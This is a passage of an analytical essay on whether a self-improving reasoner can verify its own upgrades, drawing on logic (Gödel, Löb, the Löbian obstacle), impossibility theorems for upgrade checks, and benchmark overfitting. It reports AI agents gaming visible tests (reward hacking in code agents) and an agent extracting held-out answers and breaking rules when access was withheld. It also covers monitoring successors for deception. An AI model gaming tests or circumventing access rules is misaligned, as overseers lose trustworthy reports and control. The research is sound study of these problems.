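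Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made an argument of this kind in 2002, attributing most of the pattern to statistical regression and a general tendency for people to think they are better than average. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski asked 929 people to estimate their intelligence and then tested it. If the least able were especially bad at judging their ability, their estimates should have been more scattered than other people's, or should have followed their real scores less closely. Gignac and Zajenkowski found little sign of either. But a year later, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the logic and grammar experiments on a large scale. Their data fitted better with a model in which weaker performers are worse at telling whether their answers are right than with one in which everyone is equally good at it.

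Much of the famous gap is therefore an artefact, but the idea behind it may still be partly correct. The artefact explanation also gives little reason to rely on self-assessment, since it assumes that nearly everybody's estimates are poor.

These studies mostly compare different people, but judging an upgrade means comparing one reasoner before and after a change. One of Kruger and Dunning's experiments came closer to this by giving some students a short lesson in logic after a test and then asking them to estimate their results again. The weakest students lowered their estimates because they could now see mistakes they had missed. If reasoning well and judging reasoning do depend on the same skill, a good upgrade will help a reasoner assess its earlier thinking, and a bad one will make that harder.

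### Learning one's own symptoms

The developers in METR's first trial were good at predicting how long each task would take, but not at judging how much difference AI made. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. They had worked on these projects for five years on average and had seen how long hundreds of similar tasks took. But they had never seen the same task done both with and without AI, so they had no such experience to draw on when judging its effect.

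Air forces give their crews that kind of feedback for hypoxia. Aircrew learn to recognise their own symptoms by breathing thin air in a chamber, where instructors know the oxygen level. In a survey of 341 military aircrew for *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms*, 46 reported having been hypoxic in flight, and most of them had recognised it from their experience in the chamber. The survey probably makes the training look better than it is, because anyone who failed to notice an episode could not report it. The training also works better for some people than for others. In *Hyperventilation and Hypoxia Hangover During Normobaric Hypoxia Training in Hawk Simulator*, pilots typically completed the emergency procedures within 25 to 42 seconds of recognising their symptoms, but one took 340 seconds.

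The training depends on two features of hypoxia that an upgrade may not share. First, hypoxia wears off, so pilots can review what happened with a clear head and compare it with the instructor's record. Sleep loss and drugs wear off too, and a developer can stop using the AI tool, but a reasoner that overwrites its old version has no clear-headed state to return to. Second, hypoxia tends to produce the same symptoms each time, so a pilot who has experienced them in the chamber can recognise them in flight. Developers could give a reasoner similar practice by planting known defects in copies of it and showing it the results. It might then learn to recognise those defects in itself, but an upgrade could introduce a defect that nobody had thought to plant.

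## Can a reasoner prove that its upgrade is sound?

Short trials can mislead a reasoner, and so can a saved copy of its old version. A mathematical proof looks safer because anyone can check it line by line without weighing evidence. A reasoner could therefore adopt a candidate only when it has a proof that the candidate is better. This would be a *sound check*, one that approves only improvements, as long as everything the reasoner can prove is true. But the reasoner cannot prove that this condition holds, for a reason the logician Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931.

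### Why a consistent system cannot vouch for itself

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A well-known example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Under the usual rules of logic, an inconsistent system can prove every statement, so its proofs give no evidence that a statement is true.

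Gödel found a way to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Any system that can handle basic arithmetic can therefore express claims about its own proofs, including a sentence G that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". His second incompleteness theorem then follows in four steps:

1. If the system proved G, it could also check that proof, and so prove that G has a proof. But G says that it has none, so the system would have contradicted itself.
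2. Therefore, if the system is consistent, G has no proof. This is what G says, so G is true.
3. The system can carry out this reasoning too, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G".
4. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could combine the two results to prove G. By the first step, it would then be inconsistent.

A system of this kind can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything. A reasoner that found such a proof should be alarmed, because the proof would show that its own system is inconsistent.

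Instead of a general guarantee, the reasoner might try to prove only "if S has a proof, then S is true" for a particular statement S. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that a system can prove this only if it can already prove S. His argument starts by assuming that the system can prove the conditional, and it uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then S is true".

1. If L has a proof, the system can also prove that L has a proof. From these two results it can derive S, so S has a proof too.
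2. By assumption, S is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, S is true.
3. That is exactly what L says, so the system has now proved L.
4. The system can check this proof and conclude that L has a proof. By the second step, it can then prove S.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which S is "0 = 1". Löb's theorem applies more directly to upgrades. If a system could prove "if this system proves that the candidate is better, then the candidate is better", it could also prove that the candidate is better, even if the candidate is worse.

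The argument also applies beyond formal proofs. It uses only a few facts about provability, and many philosophers and economists make similar assumptions about knowledge, such as that people who know something also know that they know it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and it offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

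### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out a difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an AI that modifies itself, and called it the *Löbian obstacle*. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through a simple version. The agent in this version has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. This component can suggest another action, but it must supply a proof that the action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and the default if not.

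The designers can see that this agent will never do worse than its default, on average, provided that the theorems of its formal system are true. Suppose the suggested action is to replace the agent with a successor of the same design, with the same formal system and a default at least as good. The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will depart from its default only when the successor has a proof that departing is no worse. To approve the successor, the agent has to conclude that such departures really will be no worse.

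The agent could check any one of the successor's proofs. But it has to decide before the successor has found them, so it needs a general rule that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent's system can contain this rule only if the system already proves every statement the rule covers. It would then prove that every possible action, including disastrous ones, is at least as good as the successor's default. If the agent uses ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, it doesn't have the rule and cannot approve even an exact copy of itself by this argument. The designers avoided this problem because they could trust ZFC without having to justify that trust within ZFC.

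Fallenstein and Soares show that adding the missing rule as an axiom can make an agent put off its goal forever. Their example is an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. If it does not press the button now, it will be in the same situation a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it. Either way the goal will be achieved, so it concludes that it can wait. The later self reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

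Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. Each version's only mistake is to trust the next one completely. An agent that uses ZFC cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore blocks some bad decisions along with many good ones, and a solution has to remove it without bringing the paradox back.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered giving each successor slightly weaker axioms. If ZFC is system 0, system 1 adds the rule that whatever system 0 proves is true, system 2 adds the same rule about system 1, and so on. An agent using system 7 can approve a successor that uses system 6, which can approve one that uses system 5. After seven rewrites, the agent is using ZFC and cannot approve any more successors. Its designers also need some reason to trust system 7, and the usual proof that these systems are consistent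 assumes more than ZFC does.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a later result that allows unlimited rewrites. It uses an infinite series of systems, each of which can trust the next, but only about certain kinds of claim. A typical example is that the AI will not have destroyed the world by any given time, which a computer could check for each time separately. The promise to press the button eventually does not qualify, because there is no time at which one could tell that it had been broken. Claims about total reward can qualify if later rewards count for less and less.

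Another option is to limit the successor's power rather than weaken its axioms. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. For a machine that edits itself, this might mean allowing it to rewrite only certain parts of its code. The machine could then benefit from better reasoning without giving the successor control, but it could never upgrade the part that acts.

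Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which avoids the choice between complete trust and none. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. A reasoner that is nearly certain of its future self's judgment can put off pressing the button for much the same reason as one that is certain.

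In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more successful method, *logical induction*. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "the trillionth digit of pi is a 7", before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, where a ticket on that statement might cost 10 cents and pay a dollar if it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to set the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could exploit any simple, predictable error in the prices, so such errors gradually disappear.

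A logical inductor also learns to trust itself. Supposing that its later probability for a claim will be above 80%, it now gives the claim a probability of about 80% or more. This resembles the total trust that Dorst and colleagues defined. The inductor also becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a given length will derive a contradiction from its axioms, even if that length is far beyond what it has had time to check. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the inductor is confident of this without having proved it.

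These guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can say in advance how long that is. The method is also far too slow to use in practice. The later self it learns to trust is the same program after more computation, not a redesigned candidate. MATS's *Abram Demski* page describes a related project in which one logical inductor represents human scientific progress and another represents AI progress. Demski is studying when the first should trust the second.

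Other recent work concerns when an agent will choose to keep its way of making decisions. In 2025, Demski and two colleagues proved a theorem about this, assuming that the agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, including what its future self will judge to be best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption. If the agent can misjudge the value of its future choices by a small amount, a change to itself can look better by at most that amount. The temptation to change would disappear entirely only if the agent's error shrank to zero as it learned, and the theorem does not show that it will. A result like this could help keep an agent from harming itself, but it would do little to help the agent recognise a real improvement.

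### Does self-improvement need a special solution?

Christiano thinks a good reasoner may not need any of these devices. In his essay on Arbital, he observes that people trust their own judgment without an axiom of self-trust. They trust it as far as experience supports it, much as they trust a wise colleague, and they change their minds when they learn something new. He considers the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". If he found that he gave it 49%, he would see that it was true and start to believe it. The example shows how a reasoner can treat a fact about its own beliefs as ordinary evidence. It doesn't show what he would finally believe, because his new belief would make the sentence false again unless the sentence refers only to his earlier opinion.

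Christiano also doubts that an AI would need the near-certainty of proof. People who disagree tend to imagine a very long series of changes, in which even a tiny risk per change adds up. But he argues that ten improvements of 30% each would make an AI almost 14 times as productive, and by then it could replace most of its early design work. If it saved up small changes until together they were worth 30%, it would lose less than a quarter of its speed. He therefore expects tens of important changes, not billions. Each version could also watch its successor at work and run ordinary tests on it.

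How reassuring this is depends on the check. In the earlier example without blind spots, an approved candidate had a 0.6% chance of being defective. If every upgrade independently carries that risk, the chance of at least one defect is about 6% after ten upgrades and over 99% after a thousand. With the blind spots, the risk per upgrade was 6.8%, so the chance of at least one defect reaches 50% after ten upgrades.

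Christiano thinks a bug is unlikely to leave a program working almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goal and hiding the change. That seems reasonable for goals, but a defect in reasoning can be much more ordinary. The forecaster's faster rule, for example, is a shortcut that usually works.

*Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply to Christiano by a researcher on the Löbian obstacle, accepts much of his case. Suppose people could build an AI that shared their values, reasoned as well as they do and had a design they understood. It could then go through ten or twenty upgrades, with each version staying in place to watch the next for deceptive plans and mistakes in reasoning. The researcher agrees that this would probably work, even if the AI caught some of a successor's bugs only after designing it.

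The researcher's doubts are about the first AI. People might test it on mathematics and find its work excellent, but they could not test how well it judges a successor that is judging another successor. They also could not run a hundred rounds of self-improvement and count how many went well. The AI might have a bad pattern of reasoning that appears too rarely to show up in tests, or only when a more intelligent successor suggests it. Humans have coped with many unfamiliar situations, but this may be because natural selection made them robust, and an artificial reasoner might not be as robust. Formal proof can give confidence about untested cases, and the researcher would still use something like it wherever a mistake would be catastrophic.

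Christiano's assumption could also fail just when it is needed, because an AI that specialises in programming might do most of the work of designing its successors before it can assess risks as well as people do. And a predecessor monitoring its successor will still miss any fault they share.

### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a system that relies entirely on proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that approves rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. Its usual goal is to maximize its expected reward over the rest of its lifetime.

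Before it makes a rewrite, the machine has to prove that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing with its present program. Continuing includes searching for other rewrites, so an improvement may not qualify if the machine is likely to find a better one soon. Schmidhuber therefore describes every rewrite as globally optimal. The proof has to account for the machine's own computing time, but it does not always need exact figures. If the machine could double the speed of a subroutine almost immediately and would keep running for a long time, it could easily prove that the change was worthwhile without calculating the total benefit.

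The proofs start from axioms about the machine's hardware, its initial program, its rewards and its environment. None of the machine's instructions can insert an invalid step into a proof, but the axioms may be false. Suppose the forecaster were a Gödel machine, and its axioms wrongly stated that reports against its current view are weak evidence. It could then prove that the faster rule was an improvement, and anyone who checked the proof would find it valid. Schmidhuber's theorem about optimal rewrites also assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine can prove only if they are inconsistent.

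The machine will miss some real improvements. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind cannot prove some true statements, and these can include statements about which rewrites are useful. Other useful rewrites have proofs that are too long to find in the time available. Fallenstein and Soares add that their agent essentially becomes a Gödel machine if its default is to keep searching for proofs. They say it would then find it very difficult to prove that any change was worthwhile, because it would have to show that the change was at least as good as whatever its future search might discover.

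Schmidhuber isn't troubled by the missed improvements, because he thinks that people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt a method because it did well in trials, without first proving from axioms that it will work. Later systems named after the Gödel machine also rely on trials. Schmidhuber helped design one of them, which is described in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues). Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical systems have generally replaced proof with tests.

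### A candidate that is good only if rejected

A check is sound if it never approves a bad change. A check that rejects everything is sound but useless, so we also want a *complete check*, one that never rejects a real improvement. A check that approves everything is complete but not sound. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automated check can be both sound and complete if it always finishes and has to handle every possible program.

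Suppose a program's true score is 1 if it outputs 1 and stops when given the input 0. Otherwise its true score is 0. The current version outputs 0, so its score is 0, and any program with a score of 1 is an improvement. Now take any check that always finishes, and write a candidate with these instructions:

1. Run the check to see whether it would approve replacing the current version with this candidate.
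2. If the check approves, output 0.
3. If the check rejects, output 1.

The candidate needs access to its own code to submit it to the check, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If the check approves the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no better than the current version, so the check is not sound. If the check rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the check is not complete. The argument works only if the check finishes, because otherwise the candidate would wait forever and output nothing.

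This example uses a very simple score, but the same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a check that evaluates one candidate at a time, their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy used to argue against blind searches for better programs. Their theorem adds an explicit example of how a candidate can exploit the check. They also verified their main theorems with the proof checker Lean.

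Moser and colleagues also rule out a search that always finds an improvement when a list contains one, which might seem easier than judging every candidate correctly. Suppose one program on the list outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 if it does not, and every other program is a copy of the current version. If the search selects the unusual program, that program is no better than the current version. If the search selects a copy or nothing, it misses the only improvement.

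Letting the check toss coins doesn't help either, even if it may give the wrong answer up to a third of the time. A computer could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict, giving an ordinary check that was always right. Keeping the check secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. Whoever proposes the changes can also gradually learn to predict the check from its past decisions.

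The theorems concern only automatic procedures, so they do not cover a check that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the trick could also work on a person, because a candidate that could predict a reviewer's verdict could behave well only if she was going to reject it.

Checks that require proof are sound if their axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that they must miss infinitely many improvements. A computer could list every improvement that a given proof system can establish, but it could not list every real improvement, because confirming that the current version scores 0 may require establishing that it will run forever. If the proof system missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add them to the computer's list and make it complete, which is impossible.

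### A rising score and a worsening program

Both guarantees become possible again if the check measures only what programs do within a fixed time. Suppose it runs every program for up to a million steps and is limited to 100 candidates. It can compare all their scores with the current version's, so it will never return a candidate that scores no better, or fail to return one when any of the 100 scores higher.

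The self-referring candidate now fails because it has to run the whole check before it can answer, and the check may run many programs for a million steps each. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

But the guarantees apply only to the proxy score, which counts correct answers given within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score but lower the true score, which counts all correct answers, however slow. Each update makes the program answer one more task correctly within the time limit but get another one wrong. The table shows an example with ten tasks.

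| Updates so far | Quick and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The check correctly finds a higher proxy score each time, so it approves all five updates. Over those updates, the program goes from answering every task correctly to getting half of them wrong. It never tries to deceive the check or refers to itself.

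This is a decline only if the program's users would have been happy to wait past the time limit. In that case, five approved updates have halved the number of correct answers they get. If answers are useless after the limit, the last version is the best. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal any such loss. Moser and colleagues recommend these tests but do not say how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the testing schedule.

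### What the theorems leave possible

Some researchers draw bleaker conclusions from similar mathematics. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system will keep a safety property after it next modifies itself. On this argument, adding a supervisor does not help, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

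This result, too, is about a method that works for every system, so it does not rule out proofs about particular ones. If a candidate replaces a slow subroutine with a faster one that always gives the same output, the reasoner may be able to prove in a few lines that the outputs match. A system that accepted only changes of this kind, or others with short proofs, could keep changing indefinitely. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as a loss of generality. The system will indeed reject some improvements, but a reasoner can become much better without recognising every possible improvement.

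Real computers also have limited memory, so in principle someone could check a particular machine by working through all its possible states. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this, but points out that the check can take impossibly long and doesn't cover what the machine might turn itself into. These practical limits are serious, but their severity depends on the machine and the changes it makes, so a theorem about the worst case can't establish it.

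Moser and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not prevent self-improvement or useful checks in restricted settings. The results also do not show how often a check will fail. The theorem is consistent with a check that misjudges one candidate in a trillion and with one that misjudges half of them, because both are imperfect.

The forecaster's faster rule does the same thing whether or not anyone approves it, so it is not one of the awkward cases. The current version can calculate that the rule will score worse on questions with balanced reports. The candidate in the proof defeats the check only because its behaviour depends on the verdict. Developers can block that construction by generating candidates without any information about how the check works or what it has approved. But the generator then cannot learn from its rejected candidates, and that feedback is one of the main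 reasons to automate the check.

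## How far do benchmarks and held-out tests break the circle?

Whether the bridge in the forecaster's example opens by June doesn't depend on which rule the forecaster uses. A test based on known outcomes therefore has an answer key that the candidate's reasoning didn't help make, so a defect that spoils the candidate's answers can't also change the key. In the example of 1,000 candidates, 60 defects disabled the reasoner's own check. A test against recorded outcomes can catch those too, as long as its questions expose them.

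An outside test can even make up for poor judgment in the reasoner. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code and mostly builds on the versions that score well on a *benchmark*, a standard test that many developers share. It usually chooses an edit after reading about one randomly picked task it failed. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyzes the agent's public logs and finds that the edits repaired that task no more often than the agent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that prompted them, while about 16 would have done so by chance. A typical edit repaired about seven tasks and broke about six.

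The agent's best score still reached 50% on a benchmark of real software problems. A version that always built on its latest working edit, even if that edit made it worse, started at 20% and never got past 23.3% in 80 attempts. He simulated edits that were as likely to hurt as to help and found that selection by test score was enough to produce both results, though other explanations remain possible. The 50% is probably a little too high because it comes from the same tasks used for selection.

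Held-out tests depend on keeping the answers out of the candidate's reach. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build other agents. They stored the answers on a separate system and released the password for the final test only after development had ended. GPT-5.3-Codex still extracted answers during an ordinary development run. When Lu and colleagues withheld an access key that the agent needed for its task, the agent broke the rules in seven of eight trials.

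### What each score gives away

*Overfitting* means matching the accidents of a particular set of examples instead of learning something that holds for new ones. A held-out test exposes it, but only while the test is fresh. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the ideal as keeping the test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. A reasoner that improves itself in many steps has to evaluate each one, so it keeps reusing the test, and each result reveals something about the test data.

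Suppose a forecaster answers a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. It submits 101 sets of answers and learns only the total score of each set. Whenever a set scores below half, the forecaster reverses every answer in it, so the sets now average about 51.3%. It then makes a final set by choosing the most common answer to each question across the sets. This final set will score about 60%, or about 69% if the forecaster starts with 401 sets, but the forecaster will still get only about half of any new questions right.

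Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, compare how large a test must be to give k accurate scores. If the developers choose all k candidates before they see any results, a standard calculation shows that it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2α²)

questions, where α is the largest acceptable error and δ is the risk that any of the scores is off by more than that. For an error of 5 percentage points and a risk of 5%, one score takes 738 questions, 100 scores take 1,659 and 10,000 scores take 2,580.

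The numbers are much worse if each candidate can depend on earlier scores, as the coin-tossing forecaster's last set did. The table leaves out some smaller factors.

| Use of the test | Required size grows with | Increase from 100 scores to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates chosen in advance | log k | 1.6 times |
| Candidates depend on earlier exact scores | k | 100 times |
| Candidates depend on earlier scores with added noise | √k | 10 times |

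The improvement in the last row goes back to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), which borrowed a technique from data privacy. The technique adds enough random noise to each answer that replacing any one person's record would hardly change what an outsider sees. Applied to a test, the noise hides the contribution of each question. The results still show how well a candidate does overall, but they make it hard to fit the candidate to particular questions.

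A year later, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger on data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 strongest and let them vote on each case. No method can be right more than half the time on such data, but the analyst's reported accuracy was over 63% on both the training and the held-out cases. The mistake in this common procedure was to use the held-out cases both to choose the measurements and to score the result.

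Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that sits between the analyst and the held-out cases and compares the candidate's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it only confirms the training score. Otherwise, it gives the held-out score with noise added. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of the truth. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the measurements informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. The program can answer a huge number of requests if few of them involve overfitting, but it stops answering after a fixed number that do.

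### Less damage than expected

By this reasoning, the best-known benchmarks should have stopped being useful tests long ago. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had been used to test image recognition for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that every model they tested did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points.

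But the pattern of losses does not fit overfitting, which should have hurt later models the most because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test. Later models tended to lose slightly less. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder, and that years of repeated testing had led to real progress.

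Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found much the same in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test throughout, while a second part, used only once, decides the winner. The two scores usually agreed closely. Even among the top entries, any loss of accuracy from overfitting was typically less than one percentage point. In most of the exceptions, the test was tiny or the organisers had not split it at random. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a group of researchers recall being "deeply surprised" that reusing tests had done so little harm.

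The competitors were people, who might exploit a test less thoroughly than a machine would. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied the same question with AI agents that developed machine-learning models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred rounds. Although the agents saw their score after each round, they did not overfit either.

Bertran and colleagues think this is because good strategies are simple. They had a language model compress each strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (roughly, word fragments), then gave the note to a fresh agent that had no access to the test. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A note that short has no room for the details of thousands of test questions, so whatever it conveyed must have been useful in general.

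But when the agents could read the test examples themselves and were told to maximise the test score at all costs, their test score was more than 10% better than their result on fresh data in 38 of 102 cases. A fresh agent given a note of up to 128 tokens failed to match the test score in all 38 of those cases, but in only 6 of the other 64. Developers could check a suspicious improvement this way, as long as they have a fresh agent that can follow the note.

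Small tests are still easy to overfit. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), an AI system used the same 20 examples both to think of changes and to decide which to keep. After ten rounds, its score on those examples had risen by as much as 24 percentage points. On 100 separate examples, its score rose 5 points in the first round, then fell to 2 points below where it had started.

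Automatic searches for the best settings of a learning algorithm fall in between. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of the searches it examined. In the rest, the overfitting was usually mild, but it sometimes led to settings worse than the defaults.

### Revealing only the verdict

Developers can reuse a test for longer if they tell the candidate's designer only whether each change was accepted. This limits the number of different sequences of answers the designer could have seen. For example, if the seventh improvement comes on the 50th submission, there are about 14 million possible sequences, but the required test size grows only with the logarithm of that number. Bertran and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 test examples, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.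 Their agents did at least as well with these yes-or-no answers as with full scores.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built an acceptance rule on this idea. The rule counts the questions on which the candidate and the current version differ, and calculates how likely the candidate's lead would be if each difference were decided by a coin toss. It then divides a fixed risk of error among all the comparisons that could arise in any possible history. With at least the chosen probability, every change it accepts over the whole run is a real improvement on the kind of task the test samples.

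The guarantee makes the rule stricter as the run goes on. Suppose the developers allow a 5% risk over the whole run and test eight candidates per round on 2,000 questions. Each candidate differs from the current version on one question in ten. In the first round, the rule can reliably detect a true improvement of about 2.7 percentage points. By round 100, after three accepted changes, the improvement has to be about 6 points. Small improvements are therefore less likely to be accepted later in the run.

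In the experiment, a language model had 200 rounds to improve a program that predicts forest types. Under ordinary methods that reuse a test, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. The new rule accepted no such changes in 60 runs. A simpler correction for repeated testing also accepted none, but with the smaller test it rejected so many good changes that the program gained only 2.35 points, compared with 7.02 under the new rule.

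The false acceptances did surprisingly little harm. One ordinary method made 75 of them in 30 runs and still finished with a real gain of 7.04 points, slightly more than the new rule. The gain measured on its test was too high by less than half a point. But the language model that proposed the changes stayed the same throughout, so a bad change could not make it worse at proposing the next one. If one in five accepted changes to a reasoner's own thinking were useless or harmful, some might well affect how it designs later candidates.

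### Faults too rare for a test to find

Suppose a candidate passes all n of a set of randomly chosen tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of n tests therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a fault that appears in one case in 10,000 with that confidence, developers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

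An AI system may take only a few hours to answer 30,000 test questions with known answers. The forecaster could answer that many old questions too, if anyone had kept the reports and outcomes. But 30,000 tests are usually far too many if each one needs an expert to grade it or has to wait for a real event.

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. If a flight-control program may fail at most once in a billion hours, showing this by the same rule would take three billion hours of faultless testing, or more than 300 years on a thousand machines. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could establish the reliability of life-critical software, because it would take far too much testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly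 found that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

Developers can get by with fewer tests when they look for a particular fault, but this works only for faults somebody has thought of. In an earlier example, a faulty candidate kept counting newspaper stories after the newspaper had retracted them. Retractions come up in only one question in 200, but the developers could write 60 questions that all involve one. If the candidate passes them all, it fails on at most about 5% of such questions, so retractions spoil at most about one forecast in 4,000. Showing the same with random questions would take about 12,000 tests.

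Once developers change a candidate in response to a failed question, that question is no longer held out, and the candidate's later success on it may mean little. In a controlled experiment by He, a small language model was shown one of its own failures and asked to revise its instructions. The model repaired a failure 20 percentage points more often when shown that failure than when shown a similar one. But repairing the failure did not reliably improve its results on new questions.

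The rule also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the cases the candidate will meet. The new ImageNet photographs came from the same source as the old ones and went through nearly the same selection, but models' accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the new ones. A candidate that answers 30,000 of last year's questions without an error may still fail far more than one in 10,000 of next year's.

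### When the score becomes the goal

A larger test reduces the role of luck in a score. It does not fix a systematic difference between the test and the real task, which a candidate can exploit on any number of questions. For example, if developers want code that runs fast on any input but measure its speed at only three input sizes, an agent may produce code that is fast only at those sizes. An extreme example is the program in the theorem by Moser and colleagues, which lost a correct answer each time its score rose.

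*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measured how often this happens. Agents based on three leading models repeatedly revised code, guided by a set of visible tests. The researchers kept a second, more realistic set hidden from the agents. On KernelBench, where the task is to speed up small programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the visible results without improving the hidden ones. The figure for ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm design problems, was 46.8%.

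The share rose with longer runs, from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. An agent that keeps working on the same visible tests may run out of real improvements and go on finding changes that help only with those tests. The study's definition of reward hacking covers all such cases, including those where the agent honestly tried to write faster code but happened to succeed only on the visible inputs.

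The researchers also had the agents criticise their own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in the score. This reduced hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It made no consistent difference on ALE-Bench, and in some settings it increased hacking. Self-criticism may help an agent notice tricks it would recognise as tricks, but it is unlikely to help when the agent believes the change is good.

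These results look much worse than those of Bertran and colleagues, whose agents also worked towards a score for many rounds. The tests probably explain the difference. Bertran's agents were scored on examples they couldn't see, drawn at random from the same data as the final test. The coding agents had access to a less realistic version of the task that took fewer resources to run, which left more room for gains that did not carry over to the real task.

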